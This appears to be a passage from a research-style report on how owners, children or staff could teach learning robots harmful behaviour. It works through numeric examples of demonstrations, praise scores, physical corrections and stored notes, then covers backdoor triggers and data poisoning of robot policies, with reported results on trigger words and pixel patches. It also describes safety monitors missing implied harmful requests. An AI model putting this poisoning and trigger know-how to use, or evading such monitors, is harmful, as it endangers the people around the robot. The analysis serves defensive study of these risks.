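The sample is small, with 40 users who varied widely around the averages. The 50 tweets may also have included further messages to the same robot, since the method as described has no step to remove them, and this would make the link look stronger than it is. Still, the difference is large, and it is evidence against the idea that anyone will become abusive when the target is a machine. If the personality explanation is right, an adult who would teach a robot to frighten his lodger probably already treats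 the lodger badly.

Attacks on delivery robots provide more recent, though rougher, evidence. An analyst quoted in The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) says about 5,000 of these robots deliver meals on American pavements, mostly without incident. But throughout 2026 people have kicked, tipped over and beaten them. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming one on the pavement and captioned the video "Protecting the world from AI". It got nearly 2.5 million views. A man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. In Los Angeles, a man crouched in front of a robot's glowing eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it again.

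Eunisses Hernandez, a member of the Los Angeles city council, thinks people who attack delivery robots feel left behind, and that the robots are the closest they get to physical contact with AI companies. Lindsay Ouellette, a psychologist at La Salle University, cites fear of losing jobs and the hope of going viral. Some residents dislike the cameras. Lautier writes in *Les robots de livraison se font tabasser en pleine rue* that some people see the robots as a private takeover of public space, while others find it funny to kick a machine that won't respond.

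Most of these explanations come from other people, and the attackers themselves have said little beyond a caption and an insult. Some of the explanations would also apply better in a home than others. Protest against AI makes little sense as a motive for someone who has just bought a robot, though a partner or lodger who never wanted it in the flat might feel much as those pedestrians do. The wish for an audience would easily apply, because anyone with a phone can film a home robot doing something appalling.

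Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how often people attack robots. Lautier writes that Kiwibot's delivery robots at Berkeley suffered 1,600 acts of vandalism in 80,000 deliveries, or one for every 50. He gives no source and doesn't say what he counts as vandalism, so the rate is unverified without a count from Kiwibot. Police records would not provide a reliable figure either. A Philadelphia police spokesperson told The Business Times that officers learn of such attacks only if people report them, and the head of Serve Robotics, one of the largest operators, said his company very rarely calls the police.

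The other available numbers measure different things. Strait and colleagues, citing the Osaka mall study, put explicit physical abuse at 8 per cent, but don't say 8 per cent of whom. Ouellette asked students what it would take for them to kick a delivery robot, and one in five said they would consider aggression for $100. Because the offer was hypothetical, their answers tell us little about how students treat robots when nobody is paying them.

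### Children with a machine to teach

Unlike the people described so far, the children in *Robots and Children that Learn Together* taught robots. Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues (2025) took several small humanoid robots into a British primary school, where 58 pupils aged eight and nine took part. The final data included 53 of them.

The robot began by guessing the answers to French questions on a tablet. In one game it had to find the French for "hand" or "foot", and in the other sort French words into masculine, feminine and plural. After each answer the child pressed a button to mark it right or wrong, and the robot adjusted its estimate of that answer. Each game lasted 15 rounds. Every child taught the robot in one game and practised alone on a tablet in the other, so that they all got a turn with the robot.

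Most of the children seem to have taken teaching seriously. Their marks were correct 89 per cent of the time in the vocabulary game and 74 per cent in the grammar game. Over 15 rounds, that is one or two wrong marks in vocabulary and about four in grammar. They also spent longer on each question when teaching than when practising alone.

Some of the wrong marks could have been pranks. Accuracy varied widely between children in the grammar game, so a few may have been wrong more often than right. But a child who mixes up *le* and *la* and a child who tells the robot rubbish for fun would get the same score, and Tarakli and colleagues do not separate them. They may have the data to make a start. Each child took a test beforehand, and the tablets recorded when a child opened the hint panel. If a child knew that *main* means hand, or had just looked it up, and still marked the right answer wrong,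 that would at least be suspicious. (It could also be a slip of the finger, so one such mark would prove nothing.)

The game also gave children little opportunity for pranks. The worst thing they could teach the robot was bad French. They were in a classroom and had heard the material from their own teacher two days before. Whenever a child marked an answer wrong, the robot and the child went over the correct answer together, so a prank would have led straight to a revision exercise.

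Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines*, gave children more freedom, but only to design machines on paper. Ten children aged 8 to 13, who had already trained an image-recognition program, worked with nine adults to invent their own teachable machines. They drew storyboards of machines that would guard the house, help with maths or deal with trouble at school. Most expected their machine to make mistakes and planned to correct it by giving it more examples or training it again.

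The researchers compared the designs against a standard list of human values. All the children wanted their machines to be capable, logical, helpful and responsible. Obedience was also common, while self-control came up less often. It seems natural for a child to want an obedient machine, and the designs suggest no ill will, but an obedient robot without much self-control would also suit a prankster. The children were also describing a good machine to adults, and they might treat one differently when no adults were present.

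Neither study gives an example of a child who taught wrongly on purpose. Tarakli's group did not test for this in the classroom. In the summary of their results, Dwivedi and colleagues mention no child who wanted to sabotage a machine, but a design exercise is poorly suited to finding one. Even if Tarakli's group had checked and found that all 53 children taught honestly, the true rate of deliberate wrong teaching could still have been about one child in twenty.

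### From abusing a robot to teaching it harm

A child who kicks a robot might also teach it to misbehave. The best reason to think so is that children in the mall and in Nishiwaki's laboratory wanted to see what the robot would do, and a robot that learns can do much more. Robovie's repertoire was soon exhausted, but a robot that learns can pick up a rude word or a dangerous way of holding scissors, then repeat it the next day in front of a grandparent. Each repetition shows the child that the prank worked and may encourage the next lesson.

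One objection to this is that teaching a robot takes much more work than abusing it. A kick takes a second and needs no plan, but the girl in the scissors case had to guide the arm twenty times. Many children who would happily kick a robot would give up after the third time. The objection is much weaker for a robot that learns from speech or praise, since saying a sentence or pressing a button is about as easy as insulting it.

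The victim is also different. The mall children were unkind to a robot, and about half of them believed that it suffered. Someone who teaches a robot to hand over scissors blades first puts a person at risk, often a family member. Children who mistreat a robot may be much more careful with a sibling, or they may be too interested in the robot to think about the sibling. We can't tell from the abuse studies, because the children in them had no way to hurt a third person through the robot.

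The setting may also affect how children treat a robot. A mall robot belongs to nobody the child knows, and the child will probably never see it again. At home, the robot belongs to the parents, who paid for it and will still be there the next day. According to the Osaka model, having an adult nearby should reduce misbehaviour. But children also spend many hours at home without an adult in the room, and they would have the robot for years instead of a few minutes, so it is hard to say whether they would abuse it more or less than a mall robot. Novelty adds to the uncertainty, since a child may lose interest in teasing the robot after a week, or may start only once the approved games have become dull.

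Nobody has yet observed children who were free to teach a learning robot something they shouldn't. The robots in the abuse studies didn't learn, and the children in Tarakli's study, whose robot did learn, had a school task to do. For now, it is reasonable to expect that some children would try, mostly out of curiosity and more often in company, but there is no basis for saying how many.

Researchers could find out by lending families a small, weak robot for a month or two. The robot would come with a few approved tasks, such as handing over a spoon or putting away toys, and could also learn some harmless but obviously naughty ones, such as tipping out a cup of water or handing over a rubber knife point first. Before the loan, the researchers would need to ask each child which of these things a robot should not do, because otherwise they could not tell a prank from clumsy teaching.

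Half the families would get a robot that keeps what it learns. The others would get one that reacts the same way at first but forgets the lesson by the next day. If children with the learning robot return to naughty lessons more often, then lasting results reward the prankster. If both groups return to them equally often, the immediate reaction is enough. The robot would log each lesson. To test whether Yamada's escalation model holds in a home, the researchers would also need to know whether the child was alone, with a friend or near a parent during each lesson. Parents would have to agree to the recording and accept that floors might get wet.

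The study would have to be fairly large. If one child in twenty taught the robot something naughty on purpose, 200 children would yield only about ten cases, enough for a rough rate but too few to compare the two robots with confidence. The study would also provide little evidence about the worst adults, because a man who wants a robot to frighten his partner is unlikely to volunteer for a study that records what he teaches it.

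## How a robot learns a harmful lesson from demonstrations, corrections and praise

Standard learning methods do little to stop someone from teaching a robot to do harm, because they treat a demonstration, a push or a word of praise as evidence of what the robot ought to do. *Divide and Repair* (2023), a paper about learning from hostile demonstrations, describes the usual assumption that whoever demonstrates a task is benign and shows the correct way to do it.

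*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) repeats a list of common teaching mistakes from earlier work: teachers leave out situations that the robot will meet, give ambiguous demonstrations, or show failed attempts. The girl in the scissors case makes none of these mistakes, because her lesson is clear and every hand-over ends with the scissors at her brother's palm.

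In Sena and Howard's formal model, the teacher has a target task in mind, defined as all the ways the robot should be able to perform it. The robot has learned the task completely once its behaviour covers that target. The model has no separate set of things the robot should never do, so a robot that completely learns a harmful task counts as a complete success.

None of the studies that introduced the methods described here included a teacher who wanted to cause harm. The methods are real, but the effects of such a teacher are calculated or inferred here. The lessons covered are visible to anyone who watches the robot do the task, unlike lessons with a hidden trigger.

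### Copying demonstrations

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in a set of demonstrations. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, give the standard loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. For N recorded moments, in each of which the robot sensed a situation s and the teacher took an action a, it is:

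L = −(1/N) Σ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives the teacher's action in that situation. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum for that moment, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore raises the probability of whatever the teacher did.

From the recording, the formula uses only what the robot sensed and what the teacher did. It has no term for why the teacher did it or for what happened to the person at the other end of the scissors.

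Suppose the family's robot arm has 50 episodes to learn from. The mother recorded 40 with the handles toward the receiver (0 degrees), and her daughter added 10 with the blades toward the receiver (180 degrees). The camera view is the same in all of them. The result depends on the kind of policy the family trains and the episodes they use.

A policy that learns the whole distribution of actions minimises its loss by assigning a probability of 0.8 to passing the scissors handles first and 0.2 to passing them blades first. It then passes them blades first about 20 per cent of the time. If the family asks for scissors ten times, the chance of getting them blades first at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

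A policy that predicts a single angle and minimises squared error instead outputs the angle x that makes 40x² + 10(180 − x)² smallest, which is the average, 36 degrees. The arm then holds out the scissors at an angle that nobody taught it. Datres and colleagues explain that the average of several valid actions is usually not a valid action itself. In their example, a robot arm can often reach the same point with its joints in two quite different positions, but it may miss the point if its joints are halfway between them.

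The third possibility is that someone takes the policy trained on the mother's episodes and fine-tunes it on the last ten alone. The loss now covers only the daughter's episodes, and nothing in it rewards the policy for remembering the other 40. With enough training, the arm hands over the scissors blades first nearly every time. (Fine-tuning can also wear away safety training that the model had before it reached the home.)

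So the same ten episodes can produce an occasional dangerous hand-over, a permanent slant or an almost completely reversed habit. Smaller technical choices also affect the result. A policy that minimises the absolute error outputs the median, which is 0 degrees, so the girl's episodes have no effect until they make up more than half of the total. The same happens if the program stores the angle as a sine and a cosine and averages those. Engineers choose between these options for reasons unrelated to pranks.

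Many newer policies can represent more than one way to do a task. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) gives the loss for one such method, flow matching, alongside the loss for behavioural cloning. In training, the network learns the direction a − z from a random starting point z to a demonstrated action a. To act, the robot picks a new random starting point and follows the learned directions. Some starting points lead to a handles-first hand-over and others to a blades-first one. The training error is squared here as well, but it measures the error in the direction at a point along the way, so the policy doesn't have to average the two hand-overs. This loss also has no term for the teacher's intent.

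Such policies can still occasionally produce a slanted hand-over. Datres and colleagues show that when a program turns random numbers into well-separated actions, either a tiny change in the numbers can flip the result from one action to another, or some numbers produce actions in between.

Datres and colleagues also study policies that learn a small hidden code for the choice between actions. During training, one part of the network turns the demonstrated action into the code, and another part reconstructs the action from it. A penalty keeps the code close to what the robot could guess without seeing the action. They prove that the code carries less information as engineers strengthen this penalty. The code needs about 0.72 bits per hand-over to tell the mother's episodes from the daughter's without error. If the penalty removes that information and the network minimises squared error, the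 policy outputs the average angle, 36 degrees. An engineer who sets the penalty to make training smoother can therefore also change which kind of danger the family faces.

On standard simulated robot tasks, Datres and colleagues found few situations in which the demonstrations really offered several different actions, and policies that predict a single action remained competitive. A maker who tested only on such tasks would have little reason to abandon the averaging policy.

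Ordinary quality control may not remove the girl's episodes. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) built a filter for demonstrations that are hard to copy, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. They train a policy on all the demonstrations, let the robot attempt the task and record which attempts succeed. A small classifier then learns which situations tend to lead to success, and the program discards demonstrations that resemble the failures. The filter raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points over training on the full set.

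The method starts from demonstrations that all succeeded, and the girl's did too, if success means that the scissors reached the other person. If passing them blades first is easier for the gripper, the filter might even keep her episodes and throw out her mother's. Chen and colleagues also need someone or something to label each attempt a success or a failure, and a child who got that job at home could label every safe hand-over a failure.

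### Praise and blame

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a well-known way for a program to learn from a trainer's scores.

A TAMER program learns a model that predicts the score its trainer would give each action in each situation. When the trainer gives a score, the program compares it with the predicted score and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. It then takes the action with the highest predicted score in the new situation. If no score arrives, the program doesn't change the model, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. It keeps using the model after the trainer leaves.

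Many other learning programs also receive a reward built in by the programmer, such as points for reaching a goal. Knox and Stone left this out to give the trainer full control. They assume that the trainer understands what good performance is and scores accordingly, but the program cannot check either assumption. The best policy is the one the trainer scores highest, and the trainer can teach the program "any behavior that its model can represent".

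*Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, describes how Knox trained Nexi, a wheeled robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, by scoring its actions. He held a remote control with one button for +1 and another for −1. The program assigned each score to what Nexi had done between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. Knox taught the robot to drive up to an object and stop close to it, which took 27 minutes of active training. He also taught it to turn away from the object and, in a behaviour he called "toy tantrum", to swing from side to side until it got the object back.

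Knox used the same learning program each time and changed only the scores and the way he moved the object around. The experiment shows that one program can learn opposite behaviours from the same two buttons. Knox was an expert who wanted the experiment to work, so it doesn't show how quickly a ten-year-old could do the same.

A running estimate shows what a hostile trainer can do with them. Let V be the score that the program predicts for handing over scissors handles first. After each new score h, it moves V a fifth of the way toward h:

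new V = V + 0.2 × (h − V)

The mother has praised this action so often that V stands at +1. Her daughter now scores it −1 every time. Her first button press lowers V to 0.6, the second to 0.28, the third to 0.024 and the fourth to −0.18, at which point the program predicts that people will dislike the action.

The arm's next choice depends on the values of its other actions. If nobody has ever scored blades first, that action still has a value of 0, which is now higher than the usual action's −0.18, so the arm switches to it. Blame can thus make a robot try a rarely used action by lowering the value of its usual one. Knox and his colleagues rely on this in honest training, where the trainer punishes the robot to make it try something else.

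If the girl then praises the blades-first hand-over four times, its value rises to 0.59. To undo that, her mother has to see the arm do it and scold it three times, and even then the values of the two hand-overs are almost equal, at −0.19 and −0.18. She can't praise the safe hand-over until the arm switches back, because the arm never performs it before then.

A single mistaken score does much less damage, by design. Nexi's program predicts the score for an action by averaging scores that action received in similar situations. With 25 scores on file, it averages the five from the most similar situations, which limits the effect of an accidental score. But a determined trainer needs a majority of only those five, so three inverted scores in the right situation can outweigh two honest ones, and the other 20 are not counted.

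*Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) reports a test with random rather than deliberate errors, in which each judgement had a fixed probability of being wrong. The robot learned the task completely as long as that probability was below one half. At one half, yes-or-no feedback carries no information. The British schoolchildren who taught a robot French were, on average, wrong less than half the time, so they were good enough teachers by this standard.

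But the errors in that test were spread randomly across the task. A prankster could give the arm correct feedback on hundreds of spoons, cups and towels and reverse her praise only for scissors. Her overall error rate would be very low, even though all her feedback about scissors was false.

Research on wrong assumptions about human feedback mostly concerns smaller mistakes than trusting a hostile teacher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Milli and Dragan on two kinds of teacher, both of whom want the robot to succeed. Literal teachers score how well the robot is doing, while pedagogical teachers give whatever score they think will help it learn. A robot that mistakes a literal teacher for a pedagogical one does worse than a robot that makes the opposite mistake. Some research does allow for hostile trainers. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback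 from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021), for instance, estimates how reliable each trainer is.

### Corrections by hand

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argued in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that a robot wastes information if it yields to a push and then returns to its plan. A push probably means the plan was wrong, so the robot should work out what the person wants and change the rest of the task to match.

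The robot scores each possible path using a list of features, such as how upright it holds a coffee mug and how close it stays to the table. Each feature has a weight, and the reward for a path is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The person knows the right weights, and the robot has to infer them from what the person does, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

To learn from a push, the robot needs a model of the person who gives it. Losey and colleagues use one that roboticists often call "noisily rational". The person tends to choose pushes that improve the task but sometimes misses. In a simplified version, the robot turns the push into the whole path that the person seems to want, and gives that path this probability:

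P(wanted path | weights) ∝ exp(reward of wanted path − λ × change²)

"Change" is the distance between the wanted path and the robot's plan, and λ sets how much people dislike making an effort. Paths with a higher reward under the person's true weights are exponentially more likely, so the robot can reason backward from the path to the weights. This leads to a simple update:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of wanted path − features of planned path)

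If the wanted path has more of some feature than the planned path, the robot raises that feature's weight. The number α controls how fast it learns. Losey and colleagues derive this update by assuming that the wanted path has a higher reward than the planned one. They therefore assume a well-meaning teacher whose every correction is an improvement.

In the scissors example, one feature is the clearance between the blades and the other person's hand, added up over the hand-over. Its weight starts at 0.5, so paths that keep the blades farther away score higher. The planned path has a total clearance of 6, and the girl pushes the arm onto a path with a clearance of 2. With α at 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.1 × (2 − 6) = 0.1. A second push of the same size lowers it to −0.3.

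A weight of 0.1 still gives the arm a slight preference for keeping the blades away, but a weight of −0.3 rewards it for bringing them closer, and the planner will search for ways to do that. The robot's learning method doesn't allow for a teacher who wants somebody to get hurt, so it infers that people in this house like having blades near their hands.

More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Suppose one person has the weights that the robot observes and tries to get the best result, while another has exactly the opposite weights and tries to get the worst. Because the reward is a weighted sum, reversing both the weights and the aim leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. Both people would be equally likely to push the arm in any given way, so the robot could not tell them apart however many pushes it recorded. It needs knowledge from outside the lesson, such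 as a fixed rule that blades near hands are bad.

The robot also applies the learned weights beyond the place where the teacher pushed it. Losey and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a robot pushed closer to one table will also move closer to the next. For the same reason, what the robot learns about the brother's hand will also apply to other hands, including the father's.

A rough shove may teach the robot more than a gentle nudge, because the program bends the planned path in proportion to the force. A stronger push therefore generally produces a larger difference in the features and a larger change in the weights. A child who hits such an arm for the fun of watching it jump could change its objective without meaning to.

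Losey and colleagues worried about unintended lessons. A person who pushes a mug closer to the table may tilt it by accident, and the robot would learn that tilting is good. So they built a version that changes only the one feature the person most probably meant to correct. This is sensible protection against clumsy teaching, but it would also help the robot learn the girl's intended lesson more accurately, because it would ignore her accidental changes in height or speed.

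### Spoken rules

Speech lets a teacher state a rule outright. Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, built a simulated learner that takes corrections such as "no, wipe almonds gently and slowly". The learner has to work out what the words mean and when each manner of wiping applies. In the experiments, coloured shapes stand in for the almonds and other objects.

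One design for a learning robot treats everything the teacher says as true. When the teacher states a complete rule, the robot should give it a probability of 1 at once. A partial correction such as "no, do it quickly" leaves open whether the reason is the colour, the shape or both. The robot then counts the evidence for and against each possible rule and sets the rule's probability in proportion to the evidence in its favour. A liar who states a complete false rule would mislead the robot more easily than one who only hints, because the robot would accept the rule without further evidence.

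A robot that plans with a large language model can keep the rule as a written note, without changing the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers set during training). Before the model writes a plan, the robot's software combines the request, a description of the scene and any notes that seem relevant into a text. The model writes the plan by continuing this text, so adding a note can change the plan.

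Suppose the father asks the robot to give his son the scissors. Without a note, the model might plan to grip the blades and hold the handles out to the boy. With the note "he likes his scissors blades first", it might plan to grip the handles and hold out the blades. The program that moves the arm carries out either plan with the skills it already has. That one sentence has the same effect as the girl's 20 guided hand-overs, provided that the arm can perform both grips.

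The note can affect tasks its author never mentioned, because a language model may well apply a preference about scissors to a kitchen knife. It can also have no effect, if the software doesn't retrieve it or the model refuses to follow it. The model is more likely to refuse if the note sounds dangerous. "Stab my brother" would probably fail, but a remark about how he likes his scissors sounds like a preference a helpful robot should remember.

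*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested whether safety monitors could detect harmful requests to robot-controlling models, some blunt and some in which the harm was only implied. The monitors detected nearly all the blunt requests but few of the implied ones, although people recognised the intent behind most of the implied ones. Requests for ordinary acts with a harmful purpose were the hardest to detect. All of these requests were direct instructions rather than notes stored on an earlier day. A stored note may be even harder to detect, because the harm arrives separately from the request and the father's request is innocent.

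### The nurse and the care robot

*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) gives an example of harmful teaching with much higher stakes, though it is invented, like the scissors example. A nurse in a home for older people shows a new robot how to lift patients who cannot support themselves, using a movement that hurts them. The robot learns the movement and will hurt other patients in the same way when she is off duty.

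A robot trained by behavioural cloning would easily learn this lesson. The recordings contain the positions of its joints, perhaps the forces, and pictures of a patient who ends up in a chair as planned. Adding a microphone wouldn't necessarily help. If a patient groans during the demonstrations, the groan is recorded as part of a situation in which the nurse's lift is the correct action.

Colledanchise claimed that machine learning and robot planning could not detect whether a demonstrated task hides a malicious intention. The paper he cites for this is about choosing good examples for a learner, so the claim is best read as his own judgement. To show that the danger is realistic, he cites a study in which nurses accounted for 86 per cent of murders by healthcare professionals. That figure is the nurses' share of a small group of murderers, and doesn't show how many nurses would hurt a patient,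 let alone train a robot to do it.

Later work on demonstrations has not overturned his claim. *Divide and Repair* offers a way to pick out the acceptable parts of a hostile demonstration and learn only from those, which improved the rewards the learner earned. But the method sorts behaviour rather than motives, and a kind but badly trained nurse could record the same painful lift as a hostile one. A reward for getting the patient into the chair would not mark that lift as a failure.

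*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* reports that a simple statistical test on a language model's internal activity separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. The test worked much less well after the model was trained to control a robot, especially when the harm was only implied. A nurse who states her harmful purpose aloud therefore gives a modern robot a signal to detect that a silent demonstration would not, though training for robot control seems to weaken that signal.

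A care robot may be able to reject harmful teaching without detecting the teacher's intent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, argues that any claim of safety needs clearly defined hazards and evidence from the conditions in which the robot learns and works. If the care home listed pain as a hazard and the robot could measure signs of it, the robot could reject a painful lift whether the nurse demonstrating it was cruel or badly trained. But somebody has to define that hazard beforehand, because the robot won't learn it from the demonstrations.

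### What fades, what stays and what a reset removes

How long a harmful lesson lasts depends first on when the robot learns it. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) sorts teaching methods by how closely teaching and learning follow each other. Some robots never update. Others update after the whole session, after each episode or at every step. Some combine these schedules, for instance by adjusting their grip immediately and their plans overnight.

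If the robot arm updates only once, after the session, parents have time to look through the episodes and delete the bad ones before it learns from them. If it updates at every step, its behavior may have changed before they enter the room.

People are poor judges of whether a robot is learning from them. Dallas and colleagues examined 20 studies and found that scripted movements and glances could convince teachers that a robot was learning when it was not. The teachers adjusted their timing and exaggerated their actions for it. A child could make the same mistake, and her prank would fail. The mistake is more dangerous when someone is trying to correct a harmful lesson. A mother might scold the arm, hear it apologise and believe that it has unlearned the blades-first hand-over, even though the policy that controls its movements does not learn from scolding.

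The table sets out what would weaken or remove a lesson, given how each method works.

| Where the robot keeps the lesson | What weakens it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on demonstrations | Training with many more good episodes | Deleting the bad episodes, then retraining from a clean copy |
| Estimate learned from praise and blame | New, honest scores for the same action | Restoring an earlier estimate |
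| Weights learned from corrections | Pushes in the opposite direction | Returning to the starting weights |
| Written note in memory | A later note that contradicts it, though not reliably | Deleting the note and every copy or summary of it |

Lessons from praise fade most easily, at least in the running estimate with a step of 0.2. Each new score reduces the influence of every older one by a fifth, so after ten new scores an old one has about 11 per cent of its original influence. Only new scores for that action have this effect, so the estimate will stay the same if the family puts the arm in a cupboard for a year. Nexi's program kept its old scores until newer ones outweighed them, so a bad lesson could persist in situations that nobody had revisited.

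A correction may last for seconds or for years, depending on whether the robot keeps its learned weights after the task ends. Losey and colleagues designed their robot to change how it performs the rest of the current task, and they note that people's objectives can differ from task to task and even from day to day. The girl has to push the robot again every time if it returns to its starting weights for each new task, but if it keeps the new weights, the effect of her two pushes remains until someone pushes it the other way.

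Using the robot doesn't weaken what its policy has learned, and adding good episodes dilutes the girl's ten without erasing them. Her mother would have to record another 950 good episodes, for a total of 990, to bring the rate of blades-first hand-overs down from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. Deleting the ten files and retraining is far less work, if she can tell which ten they are.

Designers could make lessons expire. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021) mentions earlier work in which the learner discards or refuses human advice after some time, because the advice may be wrong. This limits how long a bad lesson lasts, but the mother's good advice expires too. Whoever has taught the robot most recently then has the most influence, and that may well be the child who is at home every afternoon.

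"Reset" can mean several things, and a family would need to know which one its robot offers. Restarting the robot clears only what it had stored for the current task. Deleting its notes removes spoken rules but does not change the trained policy. Restoring an older policy helps only until the next round of training, unless someone also deletes the bad episodes.

A full factory reset should restore the robot's original policy and empty memory. It can fail if the robot then signs in to the owner's account and downloads the old notes, or if the maker has since trained its standard model on data from the same home. A successful reset also erases everything the mother taught, and perhaps the only recordings that could show who taught the arm to hold scissors by the handles.

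## Data poisoning by owners, from one robot to many

Data poisoning means putting examples into training data to make the trained model misbehave. The girl's scissors lesson is easy to notice, because anyone who asks the arm for scissors a few times will see it hand them over blades first. Her mother can then look for the episodes that caused it. A more careful prankster would teach the robot to misbehave only when a particular word or object, called the trigger, is present.

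Researchers have poisoned the training data of real and simulated robot arms, acting as the attackers themselves. Most of the evidence on what happens when poisoned lessons are mixed with those of many honest users comes from studies of language models.

### Why a trigger hides the lesson

Behavioural cloning can learn a trigger without any change to the method. In the earlier example, the camera recorded the same scene for the mother's 40 safe hand-overs and her daughter's 10 dangerous ones. The best policy could therefore only assign a probability of 0.8 to a safe hand-over and 0.2 to a dangerous one, which left an average loss of −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 per hand-over.

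If a red cup is on the counter in all ten of the girl's episodes and in none of her mother's, a policy that responds to the cup can give every recorded action a probability of 1, for a loss of 0. It puts blades first when the cup is there and handles first otherwise. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the policy toward using the cup.

Without the cup as a cue, the mother would have had a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of being offered the blade at least once in 20 test hand-overs. With the cue, she can test the arm all afternoon at a clear counter and see nothing wrong. Recording more good episodes doesn't help much either, because even the 950 that would dilute the open lesson don't train the policy to stop responding to a red cup if none of them shows one. She would have to record safe hand-overs with the cup in view, which she would do only by luck or if she already knew the cup was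 the cue.

This case is idealised, since a real network may miss the cup or respond to it only some of the time. The girl could also create a trigger by accident. If she always records after school, the low afternoon sun could become one.

An outsider who wanted to poison a robot would have to find a way to add examples to its training data. An owner can already do this, because the robot is designed to learn from its owner's examples. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robot models, describes a similar vulnerability in services that train a model on a customer's own examples. The customer can upload poisoned recordings for training without ever having access to the model itself. Passwords and encryption don't prevent this kind of poisoning, because the person supplying the data is authorized to do so.

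Triggers don't have to look suspicious. Li and colleagues list coloured patches, words, everyday objects and the position of the arm's joints at the start of a task. *State Backdoor* (2026), which introduced the joint-position trigger, used sets of 100 real recordings for tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, and poisoned 10 per cent of the data. It counted an attack as successful if the robot failed at its task.

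Some attacks do more than make the robot fail. *TMT* (2026) illustrates three of them on a simulated arm told to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. In one, the arm moved away from the groceries. In another, it picked up and carried a box marked as toxic instead. In the third, it approached the right object, but the gripper opened partway through, which would be dangerous if a robot were carrying boiling water over someone's feet. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes training a model to carry out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker when a certain object and a certain phrase appear together. Its tests included both simulated and physical robots.

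### Three bad episodes among 320 good ones

The test closest to a hobbyist's home setup appeared in July. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) used the LeRobot software to teach an SO-101 arm to pick up a blue Lego brick and put it on a black square. They used smolVLA, a small vision-language-action model (a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements). An operator who knew the equipment recorded 400 episodes of 15 seconds each, and they used 320 of these for training.

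Bühler and Schutera then trained one version of the policy on the 320 clean episodes alone, a second with one poisoned episode added, and a third with three added. In a poisoned episode, the instruction contained an unusual trigger word and the recorded action was a single fixed pose. Each version attempted the task 120 times on the real arm, 30 times with an ordinary instruction and 90 times with the trigger word somewhere in the instruction.

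| Poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones | Success with an ordinary instruction | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, less than 1 per cent of the total, the arm ignored the brick and went to the fixed pose. With one poisoned episode, it still moved roughly as it should but was no longer precise enough to finish the job. A family would probably take that for ordinary clumsiness, especially with an arm that fails half the time anyway. The trigger word worked at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, although it had always come first in training.

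The top row of the table shows that the arm trained without any poisoned episodes also did much worse when given the strange word, so unfamiliar wording alone accounts for part of the drop. Only the fall from 27.8 to 6.7 per cent (from 25 successes in 90 attempts to 6) should be attributed to the single poisoned episode, not the whole fall from 50 per cent. That difference is still too large to be due to chance in the attempts. But each version was trained only once, and a second run on the same episodes might have given somewhat different results.

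The claim that normal behaviour didn't suffer is also a little weaker than it sounds. Each version succeeded in about 15 of 30 attempts, and a test that small could easily miss a real drop of ten percentage points.

Bühler and Schutera describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They tested one task, one model, one arm and one trigger word, on a bench in a controlled setting. Their attack disabled the robot rather than making it dangerous. Making an arm freeze on command could work as a prank, and would be more serious if the arm were holding a hot pan, but it is very different from making an arm turn scissors round for one particular person.

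They also made the poisoned episodes by editing files rather than by moving the arm. A hobbyist who records his own episodes controls both the instruction and the movement, so he could probably produce something similar by hand. But his episodes would differ slightly, while the edited ones repeated exactly the same pose, which was probably easier to learn. A test with hand-made episodes would be simple to run and more relevant to children.

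### What a prankster would need

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, studied a subtler kind of poisoning, in which every recorded action is correct. They tested it only in a simulated car-racing game with five actions: accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The demonstrations came from a trained program, not from people. The researchers added a red square, three pixels by three, to a corner of the picture at some of the moments when the program accelerated. They left the recorded actions unchanged.

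Marking 5 per cent of the accelerating moments, or 2.31 per cent of all the data, was enough to make the policy accelerate in about 96 per cent of test pictures that contained the square. A policy trained without the square accelerated in 31 per cent of them. In normal driving the two policies performed almost the same, with average scores of 839 and 841. A less conspicuous patch of grey noise still produced acceleration 80 per cent of the time.

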